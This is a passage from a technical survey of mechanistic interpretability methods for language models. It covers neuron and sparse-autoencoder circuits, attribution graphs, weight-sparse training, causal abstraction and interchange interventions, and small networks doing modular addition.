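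The researchers raised the threshold to get circuits small enough to read. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", this left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some latents in these circuits detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause starts and ends, and help to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model uses it. Gemma also has latents that stay active through a whole noun phrase and track its number. These roles are easy to understand, but both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means each accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

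Latents were also useful for changing a model. In the 2024 version, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female. On a balanced set, its accuracy on the worst group was only 24.4% because it relied on gender. The researchers examined the 67 latents in its circuit and judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession. Removing those 55 raised the worst group's accuracy to 76.0%. They couldn't sort neurons this way because almost none were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, the worst group's accuracy reached only 41.5%.

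### Why neurons did better the second time

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same four kinds of sentence, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, but defined neurons differently. Marks and colleagues had called any coordinate of an activation a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity came before it, so their neurons included the coordinates of an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues used the MLP's hidden neurons, taken after its nonlinearity and before its output matrix.

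A circuit of hidden neurons can be much smaller than a circuit of output coordinates, because the output matrix mixes the hidden neurons together. If one hidden neuron detects plural subjects and has outgoing weights to thousands of output coordinates, the detector can be a single node in the first circuit but may require thousands in the second. The nonlinearity gives the hidden neurons a privileged basis, while the output goes into the residual stream, whose axes are close to arbitrary.

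At the same faithfulness, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. The reduction was similar in Gemma 2 2B, where the earlier study had needed 50,000 neurons. Latents still had a small advantage when the researchers scored nodes with integrated gradients, so they also changed the scoring method.

The new method, RelP, treats parts of the network as constants for a given input. Llama's nonlinearity multiplies a number $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1, and RelP holds this factor fixed, along with the attention weights and the normalisation factors. The remaining nonlinear step multiplies two numbers inside each MLP. If these are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each number by its slope and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP halves the slopes at such steps so that the credit adds up to the output. It needs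 one backward pass, while the integrated gradients that the researchers used need ten.

The researchers used RelP only to choose which neurons to keep. They tested the circuits on the unmodified network, where about 200 hidden neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

| Study | Model | Nodes | Number | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Latents and errors | 100 | Over 0.5 |
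| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Any coordinates | About 1,500 | 0.5 |
| Marks and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Latents and errors | 500 | Over 0.5 |
| Marks and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Any coordinates | About 50,000 | 0.5 |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden MLP neurons | About 200 | Nearly 1 |

The verdict seems to have changed mostly because of the choice of neurons, with the better scoring method closing the rest of the gap. The result removes the argument for SAEs that neuron circuits have to be enormous. Neuron circuits also need no error nodes, since neurons are part of the network.

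A small circuit can still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues looked up descriptions of the neurons in a 500-node circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". One neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for this task, but another is positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. The circuit broadly resembles the latent circuits: neurons in the middle layers register the subject's number at the subject and the word after it, and neurons in the last layers select the verb form at the end. The connections are much harder to take in than the nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

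### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Connections are a problem for latents too. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, point out that an SAE latent is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing the latent's influence through an MLP means following all of them. The resulting circuit either is too large to study or doesn't separate what is true of one input from what is true in general.

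Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder, in this case a wider MLP with only a few latents active at a time. Each latent reads one direction and writes another. If latent $s$ writes the direction $d_s$ and a later latent $t$ reads the direction $e_t$, then the direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ at the same token, ignoring normalisation, is

$$z_s(x) \times (d_s \cdot e_t).$$

Only the strength $z_s(x)$ depends on the input. The dot product is a fixed property of the two latents.

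Anthropic researchers extended the idea in 2025 with the cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent can write to the outputs of its own layer's MLP and later ones. If a network builds up the same feature over several layers, a single latent can represent the whole process, so a separate one is not needed for each layer.

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model. To study one input, researchers fix the attention weights and the normalisation at the values they had in the original network, so that each latent adds a definite amount to the latents it feeds. They draw the active latents as nodes, label the arrows between them with these amounts, and add error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Pruning the small contributions leaves an attribution graph.

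A 2025 graph by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic shows how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Four of its six groups of nodes represent "capital", "state", "Dallas" and "Texas". The other two promote outputs, one promoting the names of capitals in general and the other promoting "Austin". The main path runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the graph suggests that the model works out the state before the capital.

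Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same question and traced its hidden neurons. They hand-picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from the 257 with high scores, and these fell into the same six groups as in Anthropic's graph. The match is striking because the two studies used different models and different kinds of unit, but the researchers already knew the groups when they chose the neurons.

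Their interventions are better evidence. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. They also tested a single neuron from the group that promotes capitals, on 50 questions of the same type. On most of them, changing that neuron's activation alone made the model name the state instead of its capital.

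### What an attribution graph leaves out

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show that an attention head carried information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". In the line-length study, a head compared the count with the line width when determining where to attend, by rotating one curve to meet the other. A graph with fixed attention weights would not explain that comparison.

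*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the shortcomings of attribution graphs. Gao and colleagues say that Kamath and colleagues (2025) made some progress by also scoring the interactions between the two positions that a head compares, but that the results are seldom simple. The website Neuronpedia now hosts a tool that adds features for attention and lists the pairs of features that contributed most to where a head attended. Gao and colleagues also say that the fixed connections between latents are noisy, so researchers must draw a new graph for each prompt to get a clean circuit.

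Another gap is reconstruction error. An error node shows how much of an effect passed through whatever the transcoders missed, but not what they missed. If much of the effect passes through error nodes, the readable part of the graph explains little of it.

A replacement model can reproduce a network's outputs exactly on the training data and still lack mechanistic faithfulness, because it computes them differently. Suppose two quantities inside a network, $a$ and $b$, are equal on every training input. The network's layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and ignores $b$, but the transcoder's latent computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$. Their outputs match on all the data, but the attribution graph wrongly shows an arrow from $b$. If a researcher changes $a$ from 3 to 0 and leaves $b$ at 3, the network's output falls to 0 and the transcoder's stays at 3. This mistake doesn't show up in outputs on ordinary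 text, but researchers can find it by intervening on the original network, as Arora and colleagues did with the groups of neurons.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that even when the influences are correct, explaining an attribution graph is not the same as explaining a computational graph. A computational graph specifies operations, so anyone can use it to compute the output for new numbers. An attribution graph records how much each part contributed on one input, so a researcher can't run it on new text, though they can run the replacement model. In the earlier example of multiplying 2 by 3, RelP credits each number with 3 of the 6. Adding 3 and 3 would give the same credits, so they don't show whether the network multiplied or added. Reusing the halved slopes of 1.5 and 1 also gives the wrong answer for a new input. If the first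 number changes from 2 to 4, the prediction is 4 × 1.5 + 3 × 1 = 9, but the product is 12.

Bushnaq and colleagues also object to the replacement model itself. Its simple functions have a different form from those in the network, which makes it hard to relate the account to the network's weights and nonlinearities. In their view, this makes it difficult to edit the weights with predictable results or to predict how the network will behave on a different kind of text. Their own method splits the weights into pieces, but they also draw attribution graphs between those pieces, so the objection to reading influence as computation applies to their graphs as well.

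### Training a network to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI worry that circuits built from a learned dictionary reflect the dictionary as well as the network. They instead train the network so that its own neurons and channels form small circuits. A channel is one coordinate of the residual stream or of an attention head. After each training step, they keep the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, and the network is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

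They trained these transformers on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string. To find a circuit, they trained an on-off switch for each node, leaving as few nodes on as possible while the model still did the task well. Each node that was switched off was fixed at its average value. On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

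The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first MLP turns the opening quotation mark into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think a researcher could find this circuit without knowing the task.

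Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. If this explanation is right, the model should leave out the second bracket in a long nested list, because the average falls as the list grows. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. This prediction is unusually specific for a circuit explanation, and both the full sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability do make the mistake.

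These clearer circuits come from sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but also makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They expect this kind of training will never produce a frontier model. Harder tasks also have messier circuits. The parts involved in counting brackets have about 1,500 connections in total, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task.

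To learn about ordinary models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for choosing between a colon and a new line had a weaker effect. These are two examples from a small model, so they show only that the approach can work.

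The post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, written in an Anthropic fellowship programme, questions whether pruning finds circuits that the network actually uses. In its replication on three English tasks, sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker for one task. But pruning also found circuits for things the network doesn't do. In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

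If four nodes push the output by +3, −3, +2 and −2, their effects cancel in the full network, but keeping only the first node leaves a strong push of +3. A search that chooses which nodes to switch off can therefore produce behaviour that the full network doesn't have.

In another task from the post, the network had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The examples used to train the pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full network also did well when both names had the same gender, with an average probability of 0.81 for the right pronoun, so it can't have relied on the second strategy. Yet many pruned circuits failed almost completely on such sentences. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full network.

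The replication set the switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller and may have made them less faithful. The post attributes the problem to the pruning algorithm and takes no position on whether sparse training is worthwhile. The problem may be less serious for attribution graphs and circuits of hidden neurons, because those methods keep the highest-scoring nodes instead of searching for the set that gives the best result, but the post says the graphs should be checked. A commenter who works on decomposing weights reports similar problems there and suspects them in recent work on neurons, but has not verified this. The commenter recommends switching off random or deliberately harmful combinations of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once, so that a circuit that works only because certain nodes are missing would fail.

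## Searching a network for the variables of a proposed algorithm

In causal abstraction, the researcher writes down an algorithm that could solve the task, with named intermediate variables, and then looks for those variables inside the network. In a circuit search, by contrast, the researcher starts with parts of the network and works out afterwards what each part does.

The researcher proposes a location for each variable, such as a group of neurons in one layer. To test a location, they pick two inputs, a base and a source. They run the algorithm on the base, but set the variable to the value it has on the source, and record the answer. They then run the network on the base, but replace the activations at the proposed location with those from the source. If the network computes the variable there, its answer should match the algorithm's. The share of swaps on which the two answers match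 is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or interchange accuracy for short.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions even when it is unclear where the network represents each variable. A stricter criterion, constructive abstraction, therefore requires a separate block of the network for each variable.

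### Variables that cut across neurons

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a tiny network that answers "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. The obvious algorithm copies the inputs into two variables and checks that both are true. The network has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

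and answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. It gets all four possible inputs right.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable makes both of the algorithm's variables true, so it outputs "true". The hidden activation is (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Patching the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The first neuron therefore does not correspond to the first variable. However, the weights only rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and undoing that rotation gives two coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first of these gives (1, 1), which is (0.60, 1.28) in neuron activations, and the network outputs "true". Every swap in these rotated coordinates matches the algorithm.

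In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues learn it with a method called distributed alignment search:

1. Multiply the base and source activations by a rotation matrix $R$.
2. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
3. Rotate the result back with $R^{-1}$ and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer for the same swap, and adjust $R$ to reduce the error.

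The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The $k$ coordinates span a subspace, and each of them can combine every neuron in the layer, so one neuron can help to represent several variables. The researcher still has to choose the layer and $k$. When $k = 1$, the subspace is a single direction $v$ of length 1, and the patched activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

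### Two equalities inside one

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects within each pair match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a three-layer ReLU network on this task, using a random vector for each object.

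A person might first check whether the left pair matches, then the right pair, and then compare the two results. In that algorithm, replacing the left result for (A, A, B, B) with the one for (C, D, E, E) should change the answer from "true" to "false". The researchers also tried an algorithm that stores only the left result and one that stores only the identity of the first object. These are the interchange accuracies for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable, where guessing would give about 0.5:

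| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right equality | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60 in layer 1 for the two equalities, and moving the learned axes to the nearest neurons gave 0.73. The ReLU gives this layer a privileged basis, yet the variables don't line up with it. (The scores are a little flattering. They are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to fit the rotation.)

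A subspace that passes this test may still contain something simpler than the variable. The researchers searched the left-equality subspace for the identity of the first object and scored only 0.51, so the subspace seems to hold the result of the comparison rather than the objects.

The result was different on a second task, in which the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". A variable for whether the first word ("taxi") implies the second ("car") scored 1.00 in layer 9. But its subspace could be split into one part for each word, with a score of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore mostly stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them, which could not be seen from the perfect score.

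### Choosing between Mary and John

Given the start "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", language models can predict that the next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and Wang and colleagues (2023) traced the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) summarises the circuit as finding the two names, detecting which one is repeated, and predicting the other.

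Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write a signal at the last token that stops the model from choosing the repeated name. Most of that signal concerns position and directs attention away from either the first name or the second. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal, attend to the remaining name and copy that name to the end.

The position variable has only two values, first and second, so a single direction could encode it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for that direction in the layer 8 residual stream and in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured the percentage drop in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference vanished on average and anything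 higher means it reversed.

| Patched part of layer 8 | Fall in preference | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus what the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus what can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |

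The MLP rows are strange because patching one direction cut the preference almost in half, but patching the entire MLP, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the preference. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a component that the MLP's output matrix ignores.

### How a patch can wake an idle pathway

A direction passes the patching test if its value differs between the two inputs and changing it affects the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that a combination of two unrelated directions can have both properties. One, called disconnected, differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other, called dormant, would affect the output but hardly varies on normal inputs.

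Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden neurons with the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and here their outgoing weights are 0, 2 and 1. (The original has −2 in place of 2, which makes no difference to the argument.) The third neuron does all the work. The first is disconnected and the second is dormant. The table shows what happens when the base is $x = 1$ and the source is $x = 5$:

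| Patch | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Sum of the first and second neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row patches along the direction (1, 1, 0). The sum of the first two neurons is 1 on the base and 5 on the source, so the patch raises it by 4, adding 2 to each neuron. The second neuron rises to 2, a value it never has in a normal run, and adds 4 to the output. The result is the same as if this direction carried $x$ through the network.

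The first two neurons behave like the MLP in GPT-2, and the third like the residual stream that carries the signal past it. Replacing the values of both of the first two neurons has no effect, because the second neuron is 0 on the source too. Patching along their sum works only because it mixes the disconnected first neuron with the dormant second one. If the patched direction is at an angle $\alpha$ to the disconnected neuron, the patch changes the dormant neuron by an amount proportional to $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search scored only on the final output will therefore tend to find such mixtures wherever they exist.

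Such directions probably exist in most MLPs. An MLP usually has four times as many hidden neurons as outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions have no effect on its output. Some of these will vary with any signal in the residual stream, because the MLP reads from there. Some other combination of neurons will write in the direction that later heads read. Both can happen even if the MLP plays no part in the task. To check this, Makelov and colleagues repeated the search on an MLP with random weights. They kept the real MLP's output and added only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output. They found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one in the real MLP.

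They also found the problem in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, patching a suitable direction in an MLP could replace one recalled fact with another, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, while patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They proved that every such patch is equivalent to a small edit to the MLP's weights. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues (2023) had found.

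The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. Removing the part of it that can't affect the name movers made little difference, and the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified were the only components whose output along the direction depended on the order of the names. All information from earlier layers has to pass through the residual stream at that point, so no signal can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching at such bottlenecks and checking more than the final output.

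### Whether this is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the misleading direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (Geiger also co-wrote the published version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.) The reply argues that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation can have a large component in those directions.

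In the copying network, for example, the third neuron is plainly the right answer, yet four fifths of its squared length lies in directions that don't affect the output. Removing that component and patching with the rest gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the right answer fails the test.

This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the result worse, but when it is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) then also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So the copying network can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. Their general point still stands, and it means that a large ignored component isn't enough reason to reject a direction.

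Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of preferences, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so we shouldn't expect any single component to reverse many answers. Wu and colleagues also show that the main measure can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50% but the model's answer doesn't change. The experiment on facts fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, and Wu and colleagues say that the direction would probably not work on other pairs.

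The two groups largely agree about GPT-2. In their own search, Wu and colleagues got an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They add that the position signal is spread over many heads in layer 8. The two most important heads together reached less than 20%, and no head alone got above zero. The groups still disagree about whether a direction counts as part of the explanation if the network could use it but normally doesn't. For explaining how GPT-2 chooses the name, the MLP result seems decisive, since replacing everything in the MLP didn't reverse a single preference.

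### Any algorithm in any network

A rotation is only one kind of map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction also allows curved maps, provided they are reversible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, if researchers allow every such map, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under five conditions:

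- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof builds a map that itself supplies the algorithm's answers. Roughly, for one variable in one layer, each input gets its own code number, and the map turns that input's activation into a list with the code in every position. The first position stands for the variable. After a swap, the list has the source's code in the first position and the base's code in the others. No ordinary input produces such a mixed list, so the map can send it back to any unused activation. The two codes identify both inputs, and these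 determine the algorithm's answer for the swap, so the map sends the list to an activation that makes the network give that answer.

The map can give each mixed list its own activation that produces the required answer, because the mixed lists are countable and each answer has uncountably many activations. It sends each unmixed list back to the activation it came from, so the network behaves normally when nothing is swapped. The network does not need to compute the algorithm's variable, only to give different inputs distinct activations and be able to produce every answer.

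A map like this is an enormous lookup table, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn one from data. Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one by using a reversible neural network as the map. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations could not find the two equalities in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found, but the reversible network scored almost perfectly in every layer. It still scored over 80% when the network being interpreted had random weights.

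The results for indirect object identification were more extreme. The proposed algorithm had one variable, for whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the flexible map reached nearly 100% on all of them before the models were trained. Untrained models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers. The two smallest models never learn the task, and they scored lower after training than before.

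The flexible map did badly on test sentences with names missing from its own training data. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than where the model stores their order. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore one safeguard, and testing on random networks, as Geiger and colleagues had already done, is another. Their rotations scored no better than chance on small random networks, but the score rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a larger space gives even a rotation more directions to choose from.

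### Deciding which maps to allow

The natural response is to restrict the maps, and each restriction is an assumption about the concept basis. Allowing no map assumes that variables sit in groups of neurons, while allowing rotations assumes that they sit in linear subspaces. If a search with rotations fails, it could mean that the network doesn't compute the variable or that it stores the variable in some other form. Probes have the same problem, as the nonlinear colour probe for Othello-GPT showed.

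Some evidence favors rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the score for rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored near 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, though they say they can't turn it into a formal argument. However, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But they cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store symbols nonlinearly, and a search with rotations could miss those symbols.

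An experiment narrows the possible explanations to a class whose members it can't distinguish. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers state which interventions they allowed and how large that class is. Because one network can match several algorithms at once, the class may include different algorithms as well as different descriptions of the same one.

Even linear maps can find variables that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gender of a subject controls the number of its verb in Pythia-1B, so that "The man next to the counter" leads to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" leads to "are". The model doesn't behave this way, but a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation found a "variable" that changed the verb's number when the researchers swapped the subject's gender.

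Suppose one coordinate of the activation is −1 for men and 1 for women, and another is negative for singular verbs and positive for plural ones. "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1), so their coordinates sum to −2 and 0. A rotation has to write in the same direction that it reads, so patching the sum from "the woman" into "the man" moves "the man" to (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. A general linear map can read the sum and write the whole difference to the second coordinate, which gives (−1, 1) and makes the verb plural. Unlike the direction in the copying network, the direction for gender need not be disconnected, and the model may well use it to choose between "he" and "she".

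The same thing happened with a more plausible algorithm. To add 27 and 64, a model might store whether the last digits produce a carry. Replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but with the more flexible map, the swap worked in a two-dimensional plane.

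Sutter and colleagues then moved activations to points all over this plane. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. In a plane for real subject–verb agreement, by contrast, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could also be the one that changed the verb. Removing the carry plane from the model lowered its accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. The model hardly seems to need the carry plane, though this isn't proof, because other parts of a model can compensate for a removed part.

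Llama may still represent the carry, perhaps nonlinearly. Finding a nonlinear representation would require a more flexible map, but such a map could also more easily produce a match that the model doesn't use.

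## Modular addition and group multiplication: rival accounts of the same small networks

It is hard to work out how Llama adds, because addition is a tiny part of what the model does. A small network trained only on arithmetic is much easier to study, since a researcher can read all its weights and run it on every possible input. Even so, research groups have explained the same small networks in terms of different units and disagreed about which algorithm the networks use.

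The most popular task is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. For example, 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12, as on a clock.

### Addition as rotation

Place the numbers 0 to 11 around a circle, 30 degrees apart, so that each number becomes a point with a cosine and a sine as its coordinates. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles $A$ and $B$, and the coordinates of the result come from products of the old ones:

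$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B, \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B.$$

For example, in 4 + 10, the angles are 120 and 300 degrees, so the points are (−0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). The formulas give a cosine of −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5 and a sine of 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87 (to two decimals). That is the point at 60 degrees, which stands for 2. Subtracting 12 takes no separate step because 12 corresponds to a full turn of the circle.

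A network also has to score every candidate answer. If candidate $c$ has the angle $C$, the score $\cos(A+B-C)$ is 1 for the right answer but still 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3. On a second circle, where each step is 150 degrees instead of 30, the neighbours score −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, the right answer gets a total of 2 and every other answer gets at most 1. The numbers go round the first circle once and the second five times, so the circles have frequencies 1 and 5. The sines and cosines of all the frequencies form the Fourier basis, and any function of the numbers 0 to 11 is a weighted sum of them.

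### Five frequencies out of 56

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. The model soon memorised those pairs, but it began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

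The network's embeddings show no obvious structure when described in terms of the 113 separate numbers. In the Fourier basis, only six of the 56 possible frequencies are large, and later parts of the network use five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The map from neurons to output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Projecting the neurons' activations onto the corresponding directions in neuron space gives the cosine or sine of the *sum* of the inputs, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation.

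The ablation results are consistent with this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously hurt performance. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

Nanda and colleagues also used the new units to track training. They measured the network's loss when it used only the five frequencies, and this loss started falling well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. By the time of the jump, the network had built most of the general solution, and accuracy rose as the network removed what it had memorised.

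### The clock and the pizza

Finding the frequencies does not show how the network combines them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which just adds the two embeddings. Both placed the numbers on circles, but the researchers concluded that the two networks used different algorithms.

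The first algorithm, the clock, is the one in the worked example. It multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. The second, the pizza, uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Modulo 12, all pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and each other answer has a different line. The network then only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which is like finding the slice of pizza the midpoint is in. Opposite slices give the same answer, so the network needs absolute values instead of products, and it can compute each one with two ReLUs.

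The weak point is the centre, where all the lines meet:

| Sum (mod 12) | Midpoint | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | On the circle, at 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 9 | Halfway to the centre, at 210° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | At the centre | 1 | 0 |

The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by $|\cos((A-B)/2)|$, so only the pizza's score depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The researchers used this difference to test the constant-attention network. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each main circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

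A second test compared each network's gradients with respect to its two inputs. In a product $xy$, the slope with respect to $x$ is $y$ and the slope with respect to $y$ is $x$, so a network that multiplies its inputs should respond differently to changes in each, while one that only adds them should respond the same way to both. The average similarity of the two gradients was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one.

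The constant-attention network uses several circles to compensate for its weakness on pairs of opposite numbers, since a pair that is opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the ordinary network scored 100% with three.

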